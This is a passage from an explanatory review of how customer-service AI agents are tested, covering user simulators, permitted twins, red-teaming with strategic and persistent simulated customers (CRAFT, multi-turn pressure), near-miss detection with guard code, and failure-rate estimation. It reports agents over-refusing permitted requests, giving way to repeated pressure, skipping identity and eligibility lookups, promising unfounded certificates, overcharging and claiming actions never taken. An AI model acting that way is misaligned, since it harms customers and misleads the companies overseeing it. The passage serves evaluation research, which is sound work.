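| Customer messages (T) | Minimum variance of the weight | 100 conversations are worth at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 55 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 31 |
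| 20 | 9.55 | 9 |

Tennenholtz and colleagues call this growth "controllability collapse". The bound applies to the weights, not to the failure rate that a test reports. An evaluator who never applies weights avoids this source of instability, but the bias remains. In the shopping example, the simulator would consistently report 0.5. The bound also assumes that every message contributes at least η. The researchers write that a change of agent guarantees this, but a greeting that gives no information about how the conversation will end would contribute nothing.

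### Three remedies

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three changes to how a simulator is trained. The first is to use only descriptions that were true before the conversation began, such as that the customer has the flu and believes she bought insurance, because no agent can have caused those. The second is to replace the single label with a description of the customer's mood and intentions that the simulator updates at every turn, using only the conversation so far. The third is to train the simulator with a description of the agent it is talking to, such as the agent's system prompt, so that it can learn how customers respond to different agents.

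The first two can be combined. The evaluator sets a starting mood and a rule for how it changes, for example that the customer quickly loses patience when the agent misunderstands. Whether the customer ends up frustrated then depends on the agent. The researchers tried this with four shopping assistants that were not used in the simulator's training, running 500 conversations with each. The table shows the share of conversations in which the customer became frustrated.

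| Assistant | Real shoppers | Label "ends frustrated" | Low-patience rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry technical expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 38.6% |
| Very terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 14.6% |
| Empathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% |

With the label, about three-quarters of the customers became frustrated whichever assistant they had, but the share differed widely between assistants with the rule. There are no figures for real shoppers with little patience, so it is unknown whether 38.6% is the right level for the technical expert.

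A second experiment with the same four assistants compared the other remedies. Tennenholtz and colleagues estimated the variance of the correction weights with two classifiers, one trained on conversations with the old assistants and one on conversations with the new. With the standard simulator, the variance nearly tripled with each turn, from 0.24 at two turns to 5.14 at five. Describing the assistant to the simulator reduced the five-turn variance to 0.94, updating the customer's state reduced it to 0.14, and doing both reduced it to 0.05. When the simulators were based on Qwen3 instead of Google's Gemini, the variance reached 3.81 with the standard method and 0.11 with both remedies.

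Part of this improvement comes from how the weights are defined. For the simulators that update the customer's state, the researchers calculated the weights from those states instead of from a label for the whole conversation, and their theory implies that such weights should hardly vary. The length of the simulated messages is more convincing evidence. With the terse matchmaker, real shoppers wrote 11.7 words per message, the standard simulator wrote 25.4, and the simulator with both remedies wrote 11.8.

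The remedies worked less well on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Updating the user's state reduced the average number of user messages from 7.37 to 4.78, close to the real 4.31. But 21.1% of the simulated conversations contained very detailed requests, compared with 24.5% for the standard simulator and 11.5% for real conversations. Tennenholtz and colleagues write that the method "resolves these distortions", but it did so only for length. The remedy of using only prior facts was not properly tested on WildChat, because a model inferred the users' traits from finished conversations.

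In a policy test, describing the agent to the simulator can reveal the rules being tested. An airline agent's system prompt contains the cancellation rules, and a simulated customer that has read them could pick a reason that qualifies. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest using a short summary of the agent's observed behavior when the prompt is secret. Such a summary would also avoid this problem if it covered the agent's style and left out the rules.

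### What applies to DIVERT's customer

Nakash and colleagues prompted a model to play DIVERT's simulated customer and did not train it on labelled conversations, so neither the shopping calculation nor the bound on the weights applies to it. The brief gives the customer's goal and circumstances before the conversation starts, which is close to the first remedy. When the customer writes its later messages, it has the conversation so far but not the ending of the original run.

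The changed message can still bring knowledge of that ending into the conversation, and this can affect later turns. After the branch, the model playing Garcia has to continue from a history in which she has already given the invented insurance number.

A prompted customer would have a problem much like look-ahead bias if its brief came from a finished conversation. A company might be tempted to write hundreds of realistic briefs this way from its own logs. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately recreated this mistake in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. Their simulated users work from profiles drawn from real sessions in which people made things such as web apps and games with an agent's help. When the researchers changed the profiles to make annoyance with the original agent a permanent trait, the simulated users remained critical even of agents that met their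 requirements. Agreement between the resulting ranking of agents and a reference ranking fell by 0.06, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The drop was small, but the researchers found it distinguishable from chance.

Prompted customers also have faults that do not come from look-ahead bias. In the WildChat experiment, they followed their assigned profiles more rigidly than the real users those profiles described. Test results also depend on which model plays the customer. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent's success rate on τ-bench was within 10.3 points of the reference value when the customer was a model trained for the role, but off by at least 14.9 points when it was an off-the-shelf model.

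A company might save its most revealing DIVERT branches and rerun them on the next version of its agent. Each snapshot contains the old agent's messages, so the new version would have to continue from promises or mistakes that it might never have made. This tests whether the new agent can recover from them, but the company needs new full runs to find out whether the agent would make them itself.

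A company that writes briefs from its logs can check them with a comparison like Kim and colleagues'. It can run the same brief against its normal agent and against a version told to ask for the booking number three times. If the simulated customer complains equally often to both, the complaints come from the brief, not from the agent's behavior.

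## Testing permitted and prohibited requests, identity checks and persistent customers

An evaluator who can restore and rerun a conversation with sensible customer replies still has to choose which messages to try. DIVERT keeps the candidate message least similar to the original, whether or not it calls for a different decision. Other test designs start from the policy. Some change a fact that the decision depends on, so the agent should act differently. Others change only how the customer behaves, so the decision should usually stay the same.

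### Permitted twins

Suppose a company tests its airline agent only on bookings like EHGLP3, which the agent must refuse to cancel. An agent that refuses every request would get a perfect score. The company would learn only after launch that the agent also refuses to cancel bookings for insured customers with the flu. Refusing a request that the policy permits is called over-refusal.

To catch it, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, give selected prohibited cases a permitted twin that keeps the user's role, the task and the tools, and changes only what makes the request prohibited. In one example, a finance analyst asks an office assistant to summarize a confidential report and then send it to someone. The assistant may send it to an authorized colleague in finance, but not to an outsider without approval.

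Their combined score is

S = √(B × (1 − U)),

where B is the share of permitted tasks the agent completes and U is the share of prohibited requests it carries out. Three imaginary agents show the effect:

| Agent | Prohibited requests refused | Permitted requests completed | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Refuses 90% of requests at random | 90% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Decides correctly 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |

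On a test with only prohibited requests, the first agent would rank highest and the other two would be indistinguishable. An agent that refuses at random cannot score above 0.5, whatever share of requests it refuses.

The design of Asif and colleagues' test is more useful than its rankings. They call their results preliminary, and some of the figures conflict with their definitions. Each run gets exactly one outcome, yet they list Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, as completing 97% of the permitted tasks and wrongly refusing 10% of them.

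*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to customer service. Many of its test cases come in pairs with the same opening message but different private details and different correct outcomes, so an agent that guesses a default answer fails at least one of the two. Some pairs fall on either side of a policy limit, such as flight delays of 179 and 180 minutes. Each case has its own answer key, so a changed message is not scored against a key written for the original. Reviewers checked that the documents, records and customer details allow only one correct result.

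The permitted and prohibited twins can start from the same snapshot if the deciding fact comes from the customer, such as the reason for cancelling an insured booking. If the fact is in the database, the branch has to start before the agent looks up the booking. For example, if the evaluator adds insurance to EHGLP3 after the agent has read that reservation, the conversation still contains the old record, and the agent may reasonably refuse to cancel.

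*BLINDSPOT* also describes branches from snapshots, but these change the agent's action and keep the customer's earlier messages the same. For example, a branch might have the agent ask for approval instead of sending the report. The aim is to find the mildest intervention that prevents the harm. Such a branch can show how to repair an agent once a twin has shown that it needs repair.

### Permitted requests before a prohibited one

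In *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is more likely to break its policy when a customer makes several permitted requests before a prohibited one. They used a language model to write 300 policies for assistants in 30 industries and kept 1,100 prohibitions that a reader could check from the conversation alone. The assistants had no tools or customer records.

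In the simplest test, the user makes one prohibited request. In a second test, the user first makes two to four permitted requests and then a prohibited one related to the last of them. In a third, a system of language models plans the conversation, adapts to the assistant's replies for up to seven turns and tries up to five approaches for each rule. The table shows how often the assistants fully carried out the prohibited request:

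| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prohibited request | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| After 2–4 permitted requests | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 7.9% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Adaptive user, any of five attempts | 25.1% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 84.4% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their violation rates are out of date, and the comparison between the three tests is more informative. Varshney and colleagues write that models are consistently more prone to violations in longer conversations, but opening with a permitted request raised the violation rate for only one of the six models. The large increase came from users who adapted to the assistant.

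Part of that increase comes from counting a rule as broken if any of the five attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 25.1% would correspond to about 6% per attempt and 84.4% to about 31%, so repeated attempts alone can't explain the gap. The judge was also imperfect. On a sample of 26 responses, two human annotators agreed with each other more often than with the judge and dismissed some of the violations it had reported.

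A permitted opening request can matter more when the agent has tools, because granting it changes the records as well as the conversation. Suppose a customer has a business-class booking and a second booking, EHGLP3. The agent checks the first and cancels it, as the policy allows. The customer then writes, "Great, now the other one too." The agent has to check the conditions again for EHGLP3 instead of carrying over its earlier decision, a mistake that an assistant without records cannot make.

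An evaluator could save a snapshot after the first cancellation and continue from it twice, once with a request to cancel EHGLP3 and once with a request to cancel a booking that qualifies. Both branches share the same history, so the evaluator can see whether the agent distinguishes between the two requests. Making the EHGLP3 request in a fresh conversation as well would show whether the earlier cancellation affected the agent's response.

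### Customers who ask why and customers who leave

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the facts of each case fixed and changes the customer's manner. Its customer-service test has 132 cases based on the written guidelines of an earlier collection of support dialogues. Each case runs three times with a neutral customer and once with each of eight personas, such as one who gives up early or one who asks several questions at once. All eight persona conversations start from the first exchange of one neutral run, including any tool results.

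To complete a case, the agent has to make the right decision, look up what the policy requires beforehand and end the conversation correctly. The table gives the average for the 14 models with full transcripts:

| What the case requires | Cases | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse by rule, with a manager available after a refusal | 68 | 68.1% |
| Approve or refuse by rule, with no manager available | 3 | 79.0% |
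| Pass the case to a manager | 34 | 68.8% |
| Check a fact that the customer misremembers | 12 | 66.0% |
| Verify the customer's identity before acting | 10 | 86.9% |
| Act according to whether the customer insists | 5 | 79.1% |

The personas hardly affected the agents' decisions, which were wrong in 8.3% of the neutral conversations and in 7.7% to 11.5% of the others, depending on the persona. The personas mainly affected how the conversations ended. Completion fell by 7.5 percentage points with customers who wanted the reason for an outcome, 7.2 points with those who gave up early, 4.6 points with those who asked several questions at once, and 3.8 points with those worried about side effects. The other four personas changed completion by less than two points.

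The two largest drops have opposite causes. One comes from customers who give up early. In 34 cases, the policy requires the agent to refuse the request, take a callback number and then pass the case to a manager. These customers say "never mind" at the refusal, before the agent has taken the number, which lowered completion on these cases from 71.6% to 47.7%. Whether this is always the agent's mistake is debatable, since the customer has dropped the request.

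Customers who ask for a reason tend to prolong the conversation after their problem is solved. In one case, the company had removed a free-returns service from a customer's plan by mistake, and all 20 models in the full study restored it. When the neutral customer then said thanks and left, 19 models completed the case in all three runs. When the customer instead asked why the mistake had happened, 17 models passed the case to a manager, although the policy allows that only after a refusal. This wastes a manager's time but is much less serious than cancelling the wrong booking, yet both count the same in the completion score.

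The effect of one persona on a single model is uncertain by about six points either way, but the pattern across models is more certain. Of the 112 comparisons (14 models with eight personas each), about two dozen show a clear drop, while chance alone would produce about three.

Before choosing the cases, Deng and colleagues ran a pilot with one model. The customer's behavior changed the outcome only when the policy let the agent offer to pass a refused case to a manager, which makes sense because that option gives the agent a choice the customer can influence. When a case existed both with and without the option, they therefore kept the version with it, and they picked personas that had made a difference in the pilot. The effects they report will be larger than they would be with randomly selected cases and customers. The finished test also cannot confirm the pilot's result, because only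 three of the approve-or-refuse cases lack the manager option.

An evaluator who can run only a few branches could start with messages sent just after a refusal under a policy that offers a manager or an exception. A pilot on one model is not enough reason to skip testing the other rules.

### An identity check

In τ²-bench's online shop, a user ID is not enough to identify a customer, and the agent must refuse requests about someone else's account. Suppose the shop also lets customers cancel an order before it ships. A customer writes that she is Rosa Klein and wants to cancel her lamp order. The agent asks for her email address or zip code, and the evaluator saves a snapshot before she answers.

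| Customer's answer | What the agent finds | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Her correct zip code | Her account and an unshipped order | Confirm with her, then cancel |
| A wrong zip code | No matching account | Ask again and change nothing |
| Only her user ID | An account, if it looks up the ID | Ask for the email address or zip code |
| "I'm actually her brother," with her correct zip code | Her account and an unshipped order | Refuse |

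The first two answers differ only in a few digits, but the evaluator needs a separate answer key for each, because only the first should lead to a cancelled order. If the test uses prepared tool results instead of a working database, as *PersonaChatBench* does, the result for the wrong zip code has to change too.

An agent that never cancels anything would leave the correct final state in three of the four branches. The evaluator should therefore report results for the permitted branch separately or add more permitted branches. In one such branch, the customer mistypes the zip code and corrects it in the next message. The agent should then accept the correction and go ahead with the cancellation.

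The brother's answer is the hardest because his details match the account, so looking it up does not settle the matter. Only his own words show that he is someone else. In *PersonaChatBench*, identity checks were the easiest large group of cases, which Deng and colleagues explain by noting that a single tool result determines the decision. The personas also changed only the customer's manner, not the credentials. The agents in *Context2Agent Bench*, however, refunded a brother on his sister's booking in 34 of 36 attempts. Another model had built those agents from a company's documents, so some of them may have lacked the relevant rule. Even so, a high score on checks that a tool can settle is weak evidence of how an agent will handle cases like the brother's.

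### Customers who plan around the policy

Most simulated customers ask for what their brief tells them to and react to the answer. A real customer might read the policy first and plan how to get a prohibited refund. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025), an IBM study that preceded DIVERT, introduced CRAFT, a system that simulates such a customer. CRAFT finds the rules that apply to a request and plans the conversation in advance.

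The researchers selected 20 of the airline tasks in τ-bench in which the customer wants something prohibited. They ran each task with CRAFT's strategic customer and with the ordinary simulated customer, using five models as the customer and the same five as the agent. The customer succeeded only if the agent carried out the prohibited action. On average, the strategic customers succeeded in about 61% of runs and the ordinary customers in about 47%.

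These results are for models available in mid-2025, and newer agents may do much better. The ordinary customers' figure was arguably more worrying, since nearly half of their prohibited requests succeeded without any planning. The effect of strategy also varied widely between pairs of models. With GPT-4o on both sides, strategy raised the success rate from 42.5% to 70.0%, but with GPT-4o against DeepSeek-V3 it made little difference.

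The researchers added a rule for the shop that the agent must authenticate customers before sensitive actions, and tested it with 30 requests. With GPT-4o playing the customer, the five agents broke the rule in about 6% of runs with ordinary customers and 17% with strategic customers, who used planning. The agents broke this rule less often than the airline's.

All 50 cases are prohibited requests, because the researchers removed the tasks in which the customer asks only for permitted things. An agent that refuses everything would again look perfect. One defense, reminding the agent of the relevant rules before every reply, reduced violations, but without matching permitted requests the results don't show whether the agent also began refusing valid ones.

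CRAFT also has complete access to the policy, though many companies keep their policies private. A company that publishes its cancellation terms has more reason to use this kind of test than one that doesn't.

### Pressure over several turns

Changed messages can accumulate in DIVERT when one branch starts from another, but DIVERT does not plan them as a sequence. It can therefore miss an agent that refuses firmly at first but complies after the customer has asked four times.

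Suppose the customer with booking EHGLP3 keeps asking for a cancellation. The agent gives way to the first request with a probability of 1%, to the second with 3%, to the third with 8% and to the fourth with 15%, provided it has refused so far. The chance that it cancels at some point is

1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.85 ≈ 25%.

A test that stops after one request would measure 1%. If the probability stayed at 1% for each request, four requests would give the customer only about a 4% chance of succeeding. The rest of the increase comes from the agent becoming easier to persuade.

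To test a persistent customer without repeating the earlier turns, the evaluator can save a snapshot of the conversation after each refusal and run many continuations from it, each with one further request. Multiplying the shares of requests refused at each stage estimates how often the agent would refuse throughout the whole sequence. The snapshots at each stage should come from several conversations, because an agent that has refused vaguely may give in more easily than one that has cited the rule.

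*BLINDSPOT* reports a related measure, the share of runs with an initial refusal in which the agent later carries out the prohibited request. Asif and colleagues also compared simulated users who could see the agent's last reply with users who could not. In their preliminary results, all 13 models failed more often against users who could see it, which suggests that adapting to a refusal is more effective than repeating the request.

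Not every difficult customer has this effect. In *PersonaChatBench*, a persona that becomes frustrated after a refusal lowered completion by only half a point on average. That persona had no plan for getting around the policy, and many of the models were much newer than those in the CRAFT study. The two results are compatible if frustration matters less than a changing argument, but neither study tested that directly.

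An evaluator could separate the effect of pressure from that of conversation length by running two sets of branches from the snapshot after the first refusal. In one, the customer argues for the cancellation in three further messages. In the other, the customer asks two harmless questions about, say, baggage and seats, then repeats the original request. Both conversations have the same number of customer messages, so a higher rate of wrongful cancellations in the first set would suggest that the arguing caused the difference.

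Tests with persistent customers also need a permitted twin, in which the agent should grant the request. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes an airline scenario in which a customer wants to cancel because of a social event and repeatedly asks for an exception. Insisting does not make the reservation eligible, but the agent must cancel it if it meets one of the policy's conditions. In a permitted twin, the customer could argue twice and then mention that the airline has cancelled the flight. An agent that has learned to ignore persistent customers would refuse without checking the flight's status.

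In five of the cases in *PersonaChatBench*, the policy makes the correct action depend on whether the customer keeps insisting. An evaluator who changes how long the customer insists in one of these cases also has to change the answer key.

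## Correct outcomes reached without the required checks

An airline customer asks to cancel a booking and says she made it this morning. The agent cancels it without looking up the reservation. She is right, so the 24-hour rule permits the cancellation, the final database is correct and the run passes. If she had been wrong, the agent would have cancelled a booking it should not have cancelled.

A near miss is a run that ends correctly although the agent skipped a check the policy required. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) reports such runs on τ²-bench's airline tasks. The researchers saw the same fault in an assistant that books clinic appointments. When a customer gave an ID number and added "I am a Gold member", nearly every model calculated the discounted price without looking up the membership.

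A final-state check cannot detect a near miss. DIVERT relies on that check, so it would count these runs as successes.

### Guard code and the search for missing lookups

To find near misses, Rabinovich and colleagues used ToolGuard, an earlier IBM system that turns a written policy into programs. Before any conversation takes place, a language model reads the policy and writes guard code for each tool that changes records. For cancellations, the guard might look like this in simplified form:

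```
guard for cancelling a reservation:
    record = look up the reservation
    allow if the customer booked less than 24 hours ago
    allow if the airline cancelled the flight
    allow if the cabin is business class
    allow if the record shows insurance that covers the reason
    otherwise block
```

ToolGuard normally runs this code just before the agent makes a change and blocks the change if it breaks a rule. To measure near misses, the researchers run it after the conversation has ended:

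1. They find each tool call in the trajectory that changed a record.
2. They run the guard for that tool with the same arguments.
3. Whenever the guard looks something up, they search the earlier part of the trajectory for a lookup that gave the agent the same information.
4. If there is none and the final database is correct, they count a near miss.

An agent can often get the same fact in several ways. For example, a status lookup or a search that lists only available flights can show that a flight is available. For each lookup in the guard, the researchers define a set RO = {ro₁, …, roₖ} of tool calls that would supply the information. The agent was adequately informed if it made at least one call from each set before the change.

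A language model also writes the program that searches the trajectory, and some models do this badly. One researcher read roughly 400 runs by two agents and found near misses in 7% of them. Search code from Claude Sonnet 4 found exactly the same runs. Code from GPT-5.1-Codex found them all but also flagged others, giving rates of 17% and 20%, because it often missed lookups the agent had made. Anyone using this method should check a sample by hand.

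### How often agents skip a lookup

Rabinovich and colleagues ran six agents four times on each of 50 airline tasks, using a corrected version of the benchmark. Near misses made up 4% to 8.5% of all runs. Many runs changed no records and so could not contain a near miss. Among runs that changed a record, the share was 8% to 17%. A GPT-5 chat model had the highest rate, with 17 near misses in 98 such runs. GPT-OSS-120B, the main agent in the DIVERT experiments, had 8 in 93.

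These percentages understate how often a correct change lacked a check, because the 98 and 93 runs include some that ended with the wrong database and so could not count as near misses. But agents most often skipped looking up the status of a customer's new flight, and the tool for that lookup was one of two the researchers had added to the benchmark. Other near misses don't depend on the added tools. For example, agents sent refunds to the original payment method without checking that it was still in the customer's profile.

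*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) applied the idea to individual changes. In passing runs that called for a change, GPT-5.4 without any added safeguard skipped at least one lookup the guard needed for 25.4% of changes on the airline tasks and 47.6% on the shop tasks. These rates are not directly comparable with the 8% to 17% above, because they count changes instead of runs, exclude failed runs and come from a different agent.

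Higher test scores did not always mean fewer skipped lookups. Adding PolicyGuard, the same researchers' earlier checking model, raised the airline pass^4 from 46% to 58%, but 32.5% of the changes made in passing runs still lacked a lookup. PolicyGuide, which tracks the required steps throughout the conversation, reduced that share to 15.6%. The comparison is rough because each version passed a different set of runs.

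The higher rate on the shop tasks is probably less dangerous than the airline rate. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) points out that the shop's tools enforce many of the rules themselves. If an agent tries to cancel an order that is no longer pending, the tool returns an error and changes nothing. The airline's cancellation tool carries out the request even when the rules forbid it.

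The measured rate on the telecom tasks was 0%, but Kang and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of good procedure, because their guard could not represent a customer's agreement to a price or the order of steps on the customer's phone. Two of the researchers therefore used the policy and the support manual to write a checklist covering identification, diagnosis before repair, consent, the order of repairs and a final test. GPT-5.4 without safeguards succeeded in 79 of 160 runs, but only 28 of those satisfied every checklist item that applied.

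### Serious and trivial violations

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) introduced AgentPex, a Microsoft tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check each trajectory against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of the 58 τ²-bench runs where it got a perfect score.

Many of these violations are minor. The most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid. OpenAI's o4-mini made a more serious error seven times. It went ahead without verifying the customer's identity, which could expose someone else's account. Counting the two violations equally would rank Claude much lower than o4-mini, so evaluators should report skipped identity and eligibility checks separately from style violations.

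### The same words with a different record

Suppose a customer booked an economy ticket three days ago and the flight is running as planned, so she can cancel only if her insurance covers her reason. Two agents know this rule, but only one looks up the booking, while the other believes whatever the customer says about her insurance.

| Customer's message | Insurance in the record | Agent that looks it up | Agent that doesn't | Correct decision |
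|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have the flu, and I'm insured." | Yes | Cancels | Cancels | Cancel |
| "My meeting moved, and I'm insured." | Yes | Refuses | Refuses | Refuse |
| "I have the flu, and I'm insured." | No | Refuses | Cancels | Refuse |

In the second row, the customer gives a different reason that calls for a different decision, and both agents decide correctly. The fault appears only in the third row, where the customer uses the same words as in the first row but the record is different. DIVERT changes only messages, so it can expose this fault only if the record already contradicts what the customer might say, as Anya Garcia's did.

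If the trajectory shows that the agent never looked up the insurance, the evaluator doesn't need to run the third conversation. Nothing the agent read before cancelling depended on the insurance field, so with a different value in the database it would have received the same text and been just as likely to cancel. The near miss in the first row is therefore direct evidence of how the agent would treat an uninsured customer who wrote the same messages. This is a strict counterfactual even without control over the random draws, as long as the tool itself doesn't check the insurance.

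If the agent looked up the booking, the evaluator has to run the third conversation to find out whether the agent responds to the new record or ignores it.

In task 48, an airline task that resembles the third row, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy prohibits. Reddy and colleagues found that agents based on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 passed at most one run in 16. When a program compared each proposed cancellation with the record and blocked prohibited ones, the agents passed all 16. The failures alone do not show whether the agents skipped the lookup or made it and still believed the customer.

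### Changing the message, the record or the policy

An evaluator can also change the policy while keeping the customer and the record the same. Suppose an economy customer without insurance booked 18 hours ago and wants to cancel. Under the 24-hour rule, the agent should cancel. If the airline shortens the period to 12 hours, the agent should refuse the same request.

| What changes | Example | Fault it can reveal |
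|---|---|---|
| The message | "I have the flu" becomes "my meeting moved" | The agent doesn't apply the rule to the customer's reason |
| The record | Insured becomes uninsured | The agent doesn't look up the record, or ignores it |
| The policy | 24 hours becomes 12 hours | The agent follows an old or familiar rule instead of its instructions |

An agent that cancels under both versions of the policy may be relying on what it learned in training, since 24 hours is a common cancellation period at real airlines. The evaluator needs both versions, as with permitted twins.

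When the policy changes, the evaluator should run the whole conversation again. The agent wrote its messages in the saved prefix under the old rule, and they may include a promise that the customer has 24 hours to cancel. The server would have to process the prefix again anyway. The evaluator also has to update the answer key and the guard code.

### Evidence that is missing or contradicts the request

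Agents can also look something up and still act without the evidence they need. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies this with SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases, 112 of them in customer service and policy. In 86 cases the agent only judges whether a proposed action is allowed. In the others it has to investigate with tools and then take no action, one action or several. A program records what the agent has established and which customer or item it applies to, so reading that one charge was $49.99 doesn't count as evidence about another charge of the same amount.

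The best result was 67.2%, from Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents were much better at judging actions than at carrying them out. Lin and colleagues tested three model setups on both tasks, using the same 100 cases. The setups recognized 95% to 99% of the valid actions when they were given all the evidence, but completed only 28% to 52% of the cases when they had to gather the evidence and act on it themselves.

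The agents' main weakness was acting before they had completed the required investigation. In cases that called for one action, this happened in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the setup. When agents investigated first, nine of the ten setups succeeded in at least 93% of runs. These figures depend on what the researchers considered necessary. In 93% of judgments, independent annotators agreed with each other on whether a requirement was needed.

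Lin and colleagues then changed the evidence in 43 of the single-action cases while keeping the request and the tools the same. In one version, they made a decisive record unavailable. In another, possible for 22 cases, they edited a record so that it ruled out the action, much like changing a booking from insured to uninsured. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash.

The contradictory record reduced the probability of acting by 55 to 70 percentage points, and the missing record reduced it by 37 to 45 points. With the record missing, the agents still acted in 66 runs, about half of the total. In 65 of these, the agent had called the tool that normally supplies the record, although it may have asked for a different record. A near-miss search that checks only whether a lookup took place could miss this kind of failure.

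The researchers tried two variations on the missing record. In one, they presented the relevant tool results to the agent together. In the other, the person making the request said that the missing record had already been checked and was fine. The table shows how many of the 43 cases ended with an action:

| Condition | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record missing | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Record missing, tool results presented together | 18 | 14 | 13 |
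| Record missing, requester vouches for it | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The reassurance made the agents more cautious, which seems to conflict with the case of the customer who got a cancellation by saying she had booked that morning. The difference may be that her agent never looked at the record, so nothing contradicted her claim. In SafeActBench, the requester vouched for a record that the agent could not find, and mentioning the record may have drawn attention to its absence. General warnings about missing evidence had no clear effect.

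### Wrong databases without an error message

Monitoring for tool errors can miss an agent's mistakes. In Reddy and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mini failed 176 of 250 airline runs. In 78% of those failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error. The agent may also have told the customer that everything was done.

The 78% includes failures to make permitted changes as well as prohibited changes, because both leave the database wrong without causing an error. The researchers do not separate the two, but prohibited changes clearly contributed, since the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% when the researchers added four hand-written checks that could block a change. A repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain.

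Nearly all of that gain came from the check on cancellations, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The check on baggage fees blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. A faulty check like this would also distort a near-miss count, since it might require lookups that the policy doesn't. In a smaller test with the newer GPT-5.2, the checks still blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 runs.

### Runs that pass by accident

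An agent can also pass because the test stops too soon. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a τ-bench run in which a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel an uninsured basic economy booking. The agent, Mistral Large 3, should have refused, but it offered to cancel the booking and add a $100 travel certificate that had no basis in the policy. The simulated customer accepted and, in the same message, wrote the marker that ends the conversation. The agent had no chance to cancel anything, so the database stayed unchanged and the run passed.

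In another run, the same model was asked to upgrade three passengers to business class for less than $1,000 extra. It mistook the fare for one passenger, $1,197, for the fare for all three, $3,591, and quoted an additional $474. The customer accepted and ended the conversation, and this run passed too because nothing had changed. An evaluator could prevent such passes by giving the agent one more turn after the customer's last message.

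A run can also end with the correct database after the agent breaks an agreement with the customer. One customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade, but the agent charged $209. The run passed because the upgrade and the payment matched the answer key.

Cao and colleagues at the travel technology company Amadeus had GPT-5 check every passing run by three agents for broken rules, false statements about the policy or the data, claims of actions that never happened, and neglected requests or questions. Depending on the agent and domain, 27% to 78% of the passing runs had at least one of these faults. This category is much broader than near misses, and a small misstatement counts the same as an unauthorized charge.

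The researchers read all 131 flagged airline runs and agreed with about 94% of the judge's verdicts. In the run with the family emergency, however, they mistakenly say the agent invented the rule that customers can buy insurance only when they book. That rule is in the policy that Barres and colleagues print. The run would still count as faulty because the agent promised a prohibited cancellation.

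They also found tasks with contradictory scoring. The written goal allowed an alternative solution, but the database comparison failed any run that changed a record. An agent that used the alternative would therefore meet one criterion and fail the other. More runs would not resolve this, so someone has to decide whether the policy permits the alternative and then correct the answer key.

### Policies with more than one reasonable reading

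Sometimes nobody can write a correct answer key because the policy is unclear. Amazon's return policy accepts items in "unused condition", but a customer and a manager may disagree about whether shoes worn once around the house are unused. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from such gaps. It combines each of 40 return requests with ten customer personas, and every request has at least two defensible outcomes. The possible outcomes include a full or partial refund, a replacement, a refusal and a transfer to a human.

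Four models often reached different outcomes on the same request. Each model's outcomes matched across its own repeated runs more often than they matched the other models' outcomes, so the differences were not just chance. A company that replaces the model behind its agent could therefore change how it handles returns without changing its policy.

A check that compares the final database with a single correct version would mark some defensible decisions as failures. Borkakoty and colleagues instead have language models rate several qualities, such as whether the policy's text supports the decision and whether the decision addresses the customer's request. These ratings are also uncertain. Human annotators gave the same score on a five-point scale only 23% of the time, although their scores were within one point of each other 72% of the time.

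An evaluator can still test whether the agent is consistent. In *DRIP-R*, extraverted and neurotic customers got more favorable results than agreeable ones, even though the persona changes how customers talk but not which outcomes the policy can support. A company could check its own agent the same way by saving a snapshot before the customer describes the shoes, then comparing continuations that state the same facts politely or insistently. If refunds are more common after the insistent version, the agent is treating equivalent cases differently, whichever reading of "unused" the company prefers.

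## From failures found to a failure rate with real customers

An airline preparing a launch wants to know how many customers its agent will fail. That is the failure rate, the share of conversations, among those customers would really have, in which the agent fails. It depends on the customers as well as the agent. Suppose an evaluator sorts conversations by the kind of message the customer sends at a decisive point. Then

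failure rate = Σ p(m) × f(m),

where the sum covers every kind of message m, p(m) is the share of conversations in which customers send that kind, and f(m) is the share of those conversations in which the agent fails.

In an invented example, 2% of customers claim to have insurance that they lack. The agent fails in 30% of those conversations and in 1% of the others, so the failure rate is

0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0158, or 1.58%.

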